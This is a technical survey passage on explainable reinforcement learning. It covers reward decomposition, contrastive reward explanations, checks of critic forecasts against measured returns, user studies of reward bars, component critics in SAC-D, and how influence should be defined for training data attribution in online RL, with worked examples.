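*Temporal Reward Decomposition* trains a network to predict the reward at each future step. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up is worth 3.26 and flying down 3.52. Instead of one total per action, the network gives the discounted reward at each step: [0,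 0, 0, 0, 3.26] for up and [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] for down. Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, and the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

In general, the network has N + 1 outputs per action. The first N are the expected discounted rewards at each of the next N steps, and the last is the expected total after that. Each output has its own training target. The first output's target is the reward just received. For each output between the first and last, the target is the discounted output one place earlier in the next state's list, because a reward three steps away now will be two steps away then. The last output's target is the discounted sum of the next state's final two outputs. All the targets use the next action with the highest total, so the outputs describe a single policy. Towers and colleagues also tried training on the sum of the outputs, but the individual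 outputs did not converge to the right values because many different lists have the same sum.

They added the method to trained Atari agents by retraining them. The new network first learned from a million steps of recorded play, with an extra loss term that pulled its choices towards those of the original agent, and then played for four million steps itself. In a single run per game with N = 25, it scored 399 in Breakout (against 387 for the original), 1,444 in Space Invaders (against 1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (against 2,433). Training ran about 10% slower. However, retraining produces a new agent, and similar scores don't guarantee that it makes the same choice as the original in a given state, so its forecasts explain its own behaviour but not necessarily the original's.

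The forecasts show patterns that a single value can't. In Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, about as often as it could hit an alien. Rewards in these games were clipped to between −1 and 1, so where the only possible rewards were 0 and 1, the expected reward at a step was also the agent's estimated probability of getting a reward. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Towers and colleagues compared the forecasts for firing and doing nothing. The agent expected a reward slightly sooner if it fired, and after that the forecasts were the same. It probably expected to fire a moment later anyway, so the choice made little difference.

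For long tasks, each output can cover several steps. For example, six outputs can forecast the next 30 steps if each covers five, but they no longer show exactly when a reward will arrive.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trains separate predictors for an agent's finished policy, without changing the agent. The user chooses what to predict, such as a reward component or an event like "the taxi refuels". For an event, the output is its probability at each future step. Each predictor learns totals over horizons of one step, two steps and so on. To update its three-step total, it adds what just happened to its two-step total for the next state, assuming the policy chooses the next action. Subtracting the two-step total from the three-step total gives the forecast for the third step alone. The method can learn from exploratory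 data, which it needs to forecast the results of actions the policy rejects.

The test used a simulated taxi that earned 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and lost 100 for running out of fuel. Each move had a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic, which still used fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the forecasts showed a pickup at steps 4–5 and a drop-off at steps 9–10. With 9 units, they showed refuelling first and a pickup only from step 18. In another state, the policy went south despite about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east would have meant refuelling first, but the forecasts showed a comparable overall risk of running out, with more movement penalties and later rewards. A designer who saw this might decide that the penalty for running out of fuel was too small.

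Because the task was small, Ruggeri and colleagues could calculate the exact probabilities. The predictors' mean squared errors were all below 0.0006. Ruggeri and colleagues concluded that the explanations were reliable, but the largest errors are less reassuring. For actions the policy chose, the worst error in a run averaged between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the event. For rejected actions, the range was about 0.2 to 0.78. Every comparison includes a rejected action, so it can be badly wrong in some states even when the average error is small. The method doesn't affect the agent's performance, but each predictor trained for 5 million steps, ten times as many as the policy, and stored its values in a table. The paper leaves continuous problems to future work.

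Multiplying each event's probability by its reward gives the expected reward for each reward type at each step, as in the robot's table. Simulating futures, as Kim and colleagues do, gives the same breakdown without extra training if a simulator is available.

### What the comparison depends on

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) describes a contrastive question as having a *fact*, what the agent did, and a *foil*, what it might have done instead. The answer depends on the foil, so an explanation should always name it. Compared with the short branch, the robot takes the long branch to avoid slipping. If it could also stand still at no cost, taking the long branch instead would change the energy reward by −2.71 and the delivery reward by +8.1, so the reason for taking it would be delivery. Yau and colleagues use the second-best action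 as the foil. This is a sensible default when there are a few distinct actions, but when actions are finely graded, the second-best may be almost the same as the best.

The differences also have to be the ones the agent uses. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, call an explanation *sound* if its differences, each multiplied by a weight, add up to the agent's preference. For a plain sum of components, every weight is 1. Their agent predicts features of the future, such as fuel use, and combines them with a neural network, so the weights vary. To find them, the method moves gradually from the alternative's predictions to the chosen action's and averages how strongly the action value responds to each feature. Suppose the value is x × y, the alternative has x = 1 and y = 1, and the chosen action has x = 3 and y = 2.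 The weight for x is the average of y along the path, 1.5, so x contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. The weight for y is the average of x, 2, so y contributes 1 × 2 = 2. Together they account for the difference of 5 between the two action values, 6 and 1.

Under PPO, a reward difference explanation compares the critic's forecasts for two actions, but the separate policy network may favor one of them for other reasons. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the link between the forecasts and the policy's choices is weaker for methods that train the policy on measured returns, and that the forecasts hold only for the current policy. If the energy penalty is critical and a designer halves it, the retrained robot could behave differently throughout the building, and the old component values wouldn't predict its rewards.

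Errors in the values carry over to the explanation. If the critic had overestimated the time advantage in the five-component example by 1 point, the true figure would be 2. The robot would still be right to prefer the same route, but delivery and time together would only equal the costs, so the minimal set would also have to include comfort. Equal errors for both actions would cancel in the subtraction, but van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that real errors vary by state and action. In six Atari games, they found that the average value estimates of DQN, the standard deep Q-learning agent, were consistently higher than the discounted returns its final policies collected. Q-learning uses the highest estimate for the next state, and that estimate tends to be too high by chance. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to pick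 the next action and another to estimate its value, and its estimates were much closer to the measured returns.

### Checking the forecasts against returns

The most direct way to check the critic's estimates is to try both actions from the same state. An engineer restores the state, forces the chosen action, lets the policy take over and records the discounted total for each reward component. The engineer does this many times for each action, then compares the average difference between the actions in each component with the critic's estimate.

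The number of runs needed depends on how noisy the rewards are. A trip down the robot's short branch loses either 0 or 4 points to slips, with a standard deviation of 2, so the average over 100 trips has a standard error of 0.2. That is small enough to confirm the 2-point difference in slips but not the robot's overall preference of 0.29. With 400 trips, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the preference becomes clear.

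Checking each component separately can also show where an error comes from. MacGlashan and colleagues compared forecasts with returns in Lunar Lander and found a good match, except that the forecast for the landing bonus went flat after touchdown. The simulator waited many steps before giving the bonus, and nothing in the agent's input changed during the wait, so the critic couldn't predict how soon the bonus would arrive. Adding an input for the time since the lander stopped moving greatly improved the forecast.

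The usual training statistics can't replace this check. Engineers often track *explained variance*, which is 1 when the critic fits its training target perfectly. But the target often includes the critic's own earlier estimates, so a high value can be misleading. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) reports a language model test in which explained variance quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable. Measuring it against the final rewards gave a more realistic figure. The paper also describes a critic that predicted values outside 0 to 1 when the only possible rewards were 0 and 1. Checking for out-of-range predictions needs no extra runs and works for any component with known limits.

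Explaining a language model's choice of token needs particular care. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, a token's value is the value of the text with that token added, so comparing two tokens means comparing the critic's values for two almost identical texts. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested a critic on small changes in text by generating several continuations from points within a model's answers to mathematics problems and averaging their rewards. The measured success rate often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's estimate barely moved, and sometimes the estimate moved the wrong way.

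They trace part of the problem to the critic's training, in which every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward R. If v_t is the estimate at token t and v̄ is the average estimate over the answer, then

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of v_t.

Training therefore penalises any variation within an answer, even when it is correct. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three widely spaced points per answer, its error fell by 36% at the point 30% of the way through, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%.

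Other tests on language models also found these critics unreliable. *VinePPO* (2024) used 256 continuations per reasoning step and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of their average. The accuracy of PPO's critic rose during training but reached only 65%. *Start Classifying* (2026), which also used 256 continuations, found that a standard critic overestimated answers likely to fail and underestimated those likely to succeed. A reward difference explanation based on such a critic would make the gap between a good and a bad choice look too small.

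Forecasts are harder to check on physical robots, because an engineer can't restore exactly the same state hundreds of times. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares the critic's values with the returns from recorded runs. In weak stretches of otherwise successful runs, the critic of an existing method, HIL-SERL, overestimated returns on all five tasks, by an average of 0.019 to 0.114 depending on the task. Recorded runs can't test the forecasts for actions the robot didn't take.

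## Whether reward parts help users and designers

A reward explanation may appeal to people, help them understand the agent and predict what it will do, or help an engineer fix the agent. These outcomes don't always go together, and most of the evidence is about understanding.

### Describing how an agent decides

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) studied 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four map areas at each decision point. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its allies. The agent learned a separate value for each of six reward components, such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged".

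The study had four groups. The control group saw only the game and its score. A second group also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the objects that most affect the agent's value estimates. A third also saw *reward bars*, a chart of the component values for each action, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's next attack, then saw the actual attack and their group's explanation. At the end, they wrote how they thought the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions against a list of basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score.

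The group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005), but the groups that saw only one of them did not. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

The bars also showed a fault in the agent's values. The agent expected heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned with Sarsa, so its values accounted for the random attacks on allies it made while exploring. Eight participants described the fault, and all eight had seen reward bars. That is unlikely to be luck, since only about half of the participants saw the bars. More than 50 others who saw them didn't mention the fault.

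Other differences between the groups are less convincing because they could easily have happened by chance. Nine of the 13 people who wrote that the agent cared about its future score had seen reward bars, and ten of the 15 who noticed that it changed tactics when close to death had seen saliency maps.

### Identifying what an agent prioritises

Septon and colleagues asked more narrowly whether people can tell which rewards matter most to an agent. They trained several agents with different reward weights in the highway task and in Ms. Pac-Man. Participants then compared pairs of reward components, such as speeding up and keeping right, and judged which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

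The study tested reward bars both with and without *HIGHLIGHTS*, a method that summarises an agent's behaviour by picking the moments when its choice of action most affects its expected reward. Half of the participants saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and half saw moments sampled at random, and within each half only some saw reward bars. After screening, 127 participants remained for the highway and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man, all recruited online.

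Reward bars raised the share of correct answers in both environments, with p-values of 0.014 to 0.018 for the highway and below 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS helped only Ms. Pac-Man participants who had no reward bars. Adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall, although it may have helped when two priorities were close. For example, one highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People with bars and HIGHLIGHTS ranked these two priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars and random moments, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% for random moments alone. The confidence intervals for the 55% and 44% figures overlap.

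This task suits reward bars very well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because the bars nearly show the answer. The overlap is even closer in Ms. Pac-Man, where people with reward bars saw some of the same numbers that the researchers used to grade them. The reward weights didn't determine what each agent preferred, since the maze contains far more ordinary pills than ghosts, so the researchers worked out the correct answers from the agents' Q-values and actions. The format also differed, with still images for people who had reward bars and short videos for everyone else.

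Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, combine the bars and videos. Their *counterfactual videos* show the highway agent's actual drive beside the drive that would have resulted if it had taken its second-best action and then followed its policy for seven steps. In one study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation, while in another, 49 people saw three types, each for a different agent.

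| Explanation | Correct, one type each | Correct, all three types | Satisfaction out of 7, one type each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour summary only | 31% | – | 5.40 |
| Counterfactual videos | 42% | 40% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| Bars and videos | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

Combining bars and videos clearly beat using either alone in both studies, and the difference between bars and videos was not significant. In the second study the combination always came last, so people had more practice by then, but the first study doesn't have this problem and its result was almost identical. The combination probably works better because the two explanations cover different parts of the same choice. For example, a tall bar for "right lane" is hard to interpret until you see the agent give up speed to get there.

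The choice of moments also mattered. When Amitai and colleagues sampled moments at random, some revealed little about the agent's priorities. On those moments, people who saw only bars or only videos did worse than chance.

### Predicting the next action

Understanding an agent's priorities doesn't guarantee that a person can predict its actions. In the strategy game, participants predicted each attack before seeing its explanation, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier decisions. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that accuracy improved over the 14 decision points in any group.

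Explanations helped more at some decisions than at others. At four decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted the attack correctly without an explanation. At others, the agent's choice was so unexpected that no group did better than random guessing. In one of these, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, and everyone who had seen only reward bars got it wrong. Bars seemed more useful when the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of protecting an ally from a tank. Only 19 people predicted that choice, and 13 of them had seen reward bars.

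At three decision points, the group given both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. Some participants given both explanations tried to use everything they had seen, while control participants could rely on a simple rule, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", that happened to be right.

The extra information also took time to read. At every decision point, the group with both saliency maps and reward bars took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time added by maps alone and by bars alone. This group also accounted for 63% of the cases where someone ran out of time. This is probably because each reward bar came with its own set of saliency maps, so people had to work out how the two fitted together.

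The group that wrote the best descriptions of the agent also sometimes made the worst predictions. Measuring only the descriptions or only the predictions would have led to a misleading conclusion about whether the explanations work.

### Liking an explanation

People's opinions are a poor guide to which explanations help them. When Amitai and colleagues asked the 49 people who had seen all three types of explanation to rank them, 57% put the counterfactual videos first and 53% put the combination last, even though they had answered the most questions correctly with the combination. One participant wrote that "the combination is too confusing for me." In the team's other study, the people who saw only a behaviour summary gave the highest average satisfaction rating and the fewest correct answers, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

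Septon and colleagues similarly found that reward bars improved people's answers in the highway task without changing their confidence or satisfaction. In Ms. Pac-Man, people with any of the aids were somewhat more satisfied than people who saw only random moments. People with bars gave more correct answers than people with HIGHLIGHTS videos but were no more satisfied.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of explanation in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify which of these goals an agent had from a single game state and an explanation, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time. People answered correctly 53.0% of the time with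 videos of the agent in a similar situation during training, 34.9% with a summary of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, 28.7% with a text description of the next action, and 22.5% with saliency maps.

The reward summary split the forecast by time but didn't name the components. About half the time, people recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. This suggests that people outside the field can't infer a goal from the timing and size of rewards alone. The result doesn't count against reward bars, because named components would have made this task much easier.

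People also gave the summary the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, below explanations that were no better than guessing. Confidence was especially misleading for the descriptions of the next action. People who felt "very confident" about those answers were right 20.8% of the time, less often than people who felt unsure.

Understanding an agent better may not lead to better decisions about it. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), seeing game images altered so that an agent would act differently helped people understand the agents' strategies, but didn't help them choose the right agent for a task. Reward bars are a different type of explanation, but the same could be true of them, since participants in the experiments on reward bars didn't have to make that kind of choice.

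### Explaining a robot's choices

Most of these studies used games with a few actions. A robot arm's basic actions are harder to explain because they are small movements. Moving the gripper left could be a step towards any of several objects, and a reward bar for "left" would not distinguish between them.

*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by explaining larger actions. Its simulated arm has a suction gripper and a built-in routine for picking things up. Each action is a point in an overhead image, and choosing it runs the routine at that point. The arm should pick up cubes in a set order of colours and leave bowls. The reward has two components, shape and colour, and a separate network for each produces a map with one value for every point in the image. The arm adds the two maps and picks the point with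 the highest total. Both networks' updates also choose the next action this way, so the component values describe a single policy.

The method picked a correct object 90.93% of the time over ten runs, compared with 87.64% for ordinary Q-learning on the total reward, so splitting the reward didn't harm performance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations are somewhat reliable, but the evidence is weak because an agent can perform well without accurate component values.

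For each choice, the system compares the chosen point with the point that scores best on each reward component alone. This is a useful way to pick alternatives from tens of thousands of actions, since each comparison shows what the robot gave up. The results appear as a bar chart, as sentences from a template, or as text that the researchers give to ChatGPT so that a user can ask questions.

One of their example prompts contains a sign error. The chosen point has a colour value of 0.557 and a shape value of 0.516, and the alternative has 0.577 and 0.426. The differences are −0.02 for colour and +0.09 for shape, which add up to the 0.07 gap between the totals. But the prompt lists the shape difference as −0.09, which makes the chosen point look worse on both colour and shape. A language model could easily turn that into a fluent but false explanation. Software can catch such errors by checking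 that the differences add up to the gap between the totals before it passes them on.

Lu and colleagues didn't run a user study, so we don't know whether people understand the robot better with the chart, the template or the chatbot.

### Engineers reading a dashboard

In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) tested reward decomposition with people closer to its intended users. They recruited 54 software engineers, mostly students and researchers, and gave them a dashboard for an agent that manages a web application. The agent can add a server, remove one, or change a setting that gives up revenue for faster responses. Its reward has components for user satisfaction, revenue and running costs.

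The dashboard shows each component's value both as it is and after subtracting the value of the worst action for that component. The subtraction removes the part that the agent would get whatever it did. For the delivery robot, the delivery bars of 9 and 8.1 would become 0.9 and 0, and the slip bars of −2 and 0 would become 0 and 2, making it much easier to see that slips decide the choice. The dashboard also marks moments when the agent was uncertain, so engineers don't have to inspect every decision.

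The engineers answered 76% of eight multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with the 21% expected from random guessing, and averaged 77 seconds per question. Their ratings of the dashboard's usefulness were 64% positive, but 31% of the engineers answered negatively when asked whether it was easy to learn.

The dashboard study had no comparison group. Metzger and colleagues argue that one would have been unfair, because engineers without the dashboard would have had no realistic chance of understanding the agent. That may be true here, but it needs testing, because the control group in the strategy game study did well on several decisions with no explanation. A fairer comparison could have given other engineers the usual logs of states, actions and total rewards.

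The questions tested whether the engineers could find out what the agent was doing, why, and how certain it was, but didn't require them to change anything. In a worked example, Metzger and colleagues describe how a repair might begin. The dashboard shows that the agent chose to leave the system as it was rather than add a server because of a small difference in running costs, and that user satisfaction alone would not have led to this choice. An engineer who disagreed with the choice would know which weight to change. A test of repair would have to let the engineer change the weight, then retrain the agent and check whether its behaviour improved.

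### Component critics as a design tool

MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI come closest to such a test, in work on their own agents. They used *actor-critic* algorithms, which train a policy network and a critic together. As before, the critic has one output per component, but the weighted sum of the outputs guides updates to the policy network instead of picking the action directly.

SAC-D applies this to soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to counter overestimation. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component makes the estimates too low. Suppose one critic predicts 9 for delivery and −4 for slips, a total of 5, and the other predicts 7 and −1, a total of 6. The lower number for each component gives 7 − 4 = 3, which is below both totals. SAC-D instead takes all its numbers from the critic with the lower total, here 9 and −4.

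The components can also interfere with each other during training, because they share most of the network. To reduce this, the researchers added CAGrad, which reweights the components' errors at each update to maximize the improvement of the component that gains least. With both changes, the agent did slightly better than ordinary SAC on average across eight simulated environments, but it trained much more slowly. On a two-legged walker with obstacles, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad 26.

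Splitting the reward hurt performance in one environment, a simulated robot called Ant, where SAC-D without CAGrad did much worse than SAC. The robot rarely fails badly enough to end a run early, so the critic was trained on few early endings, and its component values were far off when one occurred. Errors in the expected energy penalty and expected progress can partly cancel when the critic predicts a single total, but not when it predicts each component separately. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers removed early endings from the simulation.

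### Measuring a component's influence

The influence metric of MacGlashan and colleagues replaces a costly comparison, retraining the agent without a component, with a single update to the action. Let Q be the total value, Q₋ᵢ the total without component i, wᵢ the component's weight, λ a step size, and ∇ₐ the gradient with respect to the action. The influence of component i in state s is

Iᵢ(s) = λ · ‖ ∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a) ‖ = λ · |wᵢ| · ‖ ∇ₐQᵢ(s, a) ‖.

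In the second form, everything except component i has cancelled. Dividing by the sum over all components gives the *fractional influence*.

Suppose a robot chooses a speed a, and its component values are 4a for progress, −a² for energy and a constant 100 for having a full battery. At a speed of 1, the slopes are 4, −2 and 0, so progress has 67% of the influence, energy has 33%, and the battery has none despite its large value. At a speed of 2, where the total value peaks, the slopes for progress and energy are 4 and −4, so each has 50% of the influence.

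The split is even because the components' slopes cancel at a peak of the critic's total, so no component can have more than half of the influence there. A higher share means that the policy hasn't reached a peak, or that the action is at the limit of its range. Fractional influence is therefore easier to interpret as a change over time than as a ranking of how important each component is to the agent.

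In Lunar Lander, the crash penalty's influence started high and fell during training, as the agent first learned not to crash. The landing bonus had little influence early on. The shaping terms for position, angle and speed stayed influential throughout, which matches what Juozapaitis and colleagues found with minimal sufficient explanations. Several other components never had much influence, so a designer might remove them or increase their weights.

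### Faults found and faults fixed

MacGlashan and colleagues used these tools on three faults, including the flat forecast for the landing bonus in Lunar Lander. To test whether an input for the time since the lander stopped moving would fix that forecast, they trained two new critics on recorded runs of the same policy, one with the input and one without. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the input cut the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between forecasts and returns from 0.521 to 0.996. The policy stayed the same, so the input improved the forecast without changing the agent's behaviour.

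The crash penalty can never be above zero, but once the agent had learned to land, its forecasts of the penalty fell on both sides of zero. The researchers capped the training target at zero and penalised positive forecasts. This kept the forecasts negative and made them easier to read, but the agent landed no better. The researchers also made the problem easier to see by cutting the store of past experiences from a million to 20,000.

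Only the third repair changed what an agent did. The walker with obstacles often stood still early in training. Its component values predicted almost no reward for moving forward, and the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for progress. Early in training, the agent falls much more often than it walks, so it learned to avoid falling before it learned that walking brings reward. The researchers cut the weight of the falling penalty to 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1 over about a million updates. Over ten runs, these agents made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 updates than agents with a constant penalty.

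This is a real fix, and the component values pointed to it, because a low total reward would not have shown whether the walker was falling or standing still. But watching the walker might have suggested the same fix, and MacGlashan and colleagues didn't compare designers who had component values with designers who didn't. They also note that SAC-D eventually learns good policies in both environments without these changes, so the benefit to the walker was faster learning.

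## Deciding what "influence" means when an agent makes its own data

Component values showed that the walker with obstacles stood still because it expected falls and no progress, but they can't show which of its early falls led it to expect this. Training data attribution is meant to identify those falls. In online training, though, an experience's effect can be defined in several ways, and even its sign can depend on the definition. We first have to decide what to remove from training, what to measure afterwards, and what happens to the data the agent would have collected later.

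### What to remove

"Without the slip" could mean that the robot never slipped, or that it slipped and learned nothing from it. Attribution methods generally use the second meaning. They keep the history up to and including the slip and set the weight of its update to zero. This avoids having to guess what the robot would have experienced if it hadn't slipped, but it measures only the effect of learning from the slip, not the effect of the slip itself.

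The unit whose influence is measured can also vary. PPO goes over its buffer several times, so it can use the same experience more than once, and Liu and colleagues remove only one use in one batch. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of an experience in a long-lived store, which the agent may draw on many times. For a language model, the same prompt can come up in many rounds, and we have to decide whether to count each appearance separately.

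One can also remove only the penalty. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) did this in *D'BEAST* with a simulated car whose action values are stored in a table. They logged every update, so they could replay the log from the same starting table and get exactly the same trained agent. They could then replay it without some of the updates, or keep those updates and remove only their penalties. In one case, the car approached a junction and chose to brake and steer left instead of accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, going straight in the same situation had taken it off the road.

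| Version of the log | Value of braking left minus value of accelerating straight |
|---|---|
| Complete | +6.14 |
| Episode 435's road departure without its penalty | +0.48 |
| Episode 435's road departure removed | −1.49 |

The car would have gone straight if it had learned nothing from that departure. Had it learned everything except the penalty, it would still have chosen to steer left, but by a small margin. The penalty accounts for 5.66 points of the preference for steering left, and the rest of the update, including the episode ending there, accounts for 1.97.

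Removing only the penalty can do more harm than removing the whole experience. On one training stage, a loop of road, the complete agent reached the goal from all 40 test starts. Removing all its bad experiences reduced that to 27, and removing only their penalties reduced it to 9. The agent without penalties still learned from the other rewards on those steps, which could make a dangerous action look attractive. On the full driving task, the complete agent succeeded from 33 starts and both edited versions from none. However, the edits changed about 22% of the updates in that part of training, and Irfan and colleagues didn't try removing the same number of ordinary updates, so some of the collapse may be due to how many updates they changed.

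### What to measure

The target function can be the log-probability of one action, the agent's return, or how often a behaviour appears. An experience can strongly affect one of these quantities and barely affect another. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, rewarded a language model for answering one made-up word with another, then measured the share of 20 test prompts on which the model produced the planted word. We also have to choose when to measure, for example at the end of the round or of training.

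Because training is random, one must also choose whether to measure influence on the average result alone or on the spread of results too. Most methods try to estimate the change in the average. But in an example from *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), removing one data point shifted the average only modestly while making the results much more uncertain. A score based on the average would rank that point as fairly unimportant, so someone worried about rare, dangerous training runs should probably measure the spread as well.

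### What happens to the later data

Irfan and colleagues point out that their edits to a fixed log don't show the effect of retraining, because retraining would also have changed how the car explored and when its teacher intervened. Their method is therefore a replay rather than a recollection, in which the changed car would have collected its own new data.

The difference disappears when the data don't depend on the agent, as in ordinary training on a fixed dataset. It also disappears within a single training round, because the agent collects no new data until the round is over. Hu and colleagues limit their analysis to one round for this reason.

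| Work | What is removed | Later data | What is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irfan and colleagues | Updates, or only their penalties | Replay | The preferred action, or goals reached |
| Hu and colleagues | An experience in one round's buffer | None before the measurement | Log-probability of an action, or a stand-in for the return |
| Liu and colleagues | One use of an experience in one batch | Recollection | A stand-in for the final agent's return |

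*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of advert placement in a search engine, gives a general condition for answering a "what if" question by replaying data: we must know every mechanism between the thing we change and the thing we measure. The condition holds for an image classifier, because we can run a different classifier on the same labelled images and count its errors. For an online agent, an early experience affects the final policy partly through the environment, which we usually don't know. Replaying the log then shows only what the agent would have learned from the same later data.

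We can write down exactly what replay leaves out. Let w be the weight of the experience in training, with 1 meaning "as it happened" and 0 meaning "removed". Let c be one possible history of all the later data, P_w(c) the probability that the agent collects that history, and F_w(c) the value of the target function after training on it. The expected result under recollection is

V(w) = Σ_c P_w(c) · F_w(c).

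If we change w slightly, both factors change, so by the product rule

V′ = Σ_c P(c) · F′(c) + Σ_c P′(c) · F(c),

where a prime marks a rate of change with respect to w and everything is evaluated at w = 1. The first sum is *expected replay*: the replay effect for each possible history, averaged over the histories that the original agent might have collected. The second sum is the correction for the shift in later data.

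The probabilities always add up to 1, so the values of P′(c) add up to zero, and some histories gain as much probability as others lose. The correction is therefore zero if the experience doesn't change which data the agent collects, or if every history leads to the same result. It is large when the experience makes the agent more likely to collect data that would teach it something very different.

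Complete removal splits in the same way, with no approximation:

V(1) − V(0) = Σ_c P₁(c) · [F₁(c) − F₀(c)] + Σ_c [P₁(c) − P₀(c)] · F₀(c).

### An experience that helps but looks harmful

The correction can be large enough to reverse the sign. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine, a standard problem called a *two-armed bandit*. The good arm always pays 1 and the bad arm always pays 0. The agent picks the good arm with probability p, currently 0.005, which it stores as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Each pull of the good arm adds 0.03 / p to the log-odds, where dividing by p compensates for how rarely the agent pulls that arm. Pulling the bad arm leaves the log-odds unchanged.

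The target is the probability of the good arm after one more round. The log-odds start at −5.293. A good pull adds 0.03 / 0.005 = 6, which brings them to 0.707 and the probability to 0.670. A bad pull leaves the probability at 0.005.

Now suppose an earlier experience had nudged p up slightly. We want the change in the final probability per unit of nudge.

1. If the log contains a bad pull, the final probability rises by as much as the nudge, so the effect is +1.
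2. If the log contains a good pull, the starting log-odds rise by 1 / (0.005 × 0.995) = 201 per unit. But the step 0.03 / p shrinks by 0.03 / 0.005² = 1,200 per unit, for a net change of −999.
3. To convert this to a probability, we multiply by 0.670 × 0.330 = 0.221, the slope of the probability at that point. The effect is −221.
4. Averaging over the two possible logs gives the expected replay: 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × (−221) = −0.11.
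5. The nudge also makes the good pull likelier and the bad pull less likely by the same amount. The good pull ends at 0.670 and the bad one at 0.005, so the correction is 0.670 − 0.005 = +0.665.
6. Recollection gives −0.11 + 0.665 = +0.55.

A small but finite nudge, from 0.0050 to 0.0051, shows the same thing without calculus:

| | Chance of a good pull | Result after a good pull | Result after a bad pull | Average result |
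|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 0.0050 | 0.6697 | 0.0050 | 0.008323 |
| Nudge, replay | 0.0050 | 0.6477 | 0.0051 | 0.008313 |
| Nudge, recollection | 0.0051 | 0.6477 | 0.0051 | 0.008377 |

Expected replay makes the earlier experience look harmful because a good pull in the log now produces a smaller step. It does not account for good pulls becoming more common, and the agent learns only from good pulls.

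The −0.11 is an average that does not occur in any single log. In 199 logs out of 200, the agent pulls the bad arm and the replay effect is +1, which has the right sign. In the remaining log, the effect is −221. An engineer with only one log would probably get a reasonable answer here, but would occasionally get a very wrong one.

The sign can also flip without rare actions. Suppose an agent picks the first arm with probability 1/4, and a rewarded pull raises this to 1/2. In the next round, the first arm always pays and the second pays 99% of the time. A rewarded pull in this round moves the log-odds by 1.5 divided by the probability of the arm pulled, up for the first arm and down for the second. Giving the original pull slightly more weight changes the final probability of the first arm by −0.02 per unit of weight under expected replay and by +0.22 under recollection. The same reversal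 happens with any second-round learning rate above 1, as long as the second arm pays often enough. These are very large steps, so the example proves that the reversal is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

### When the log is not enough

More replays can't close the gap in general. An engineer could know the probability of every later history under the original agent, and what the agent would have learned from each one with the experience at any weight. Even this provably doesn't determine the recollection effect.

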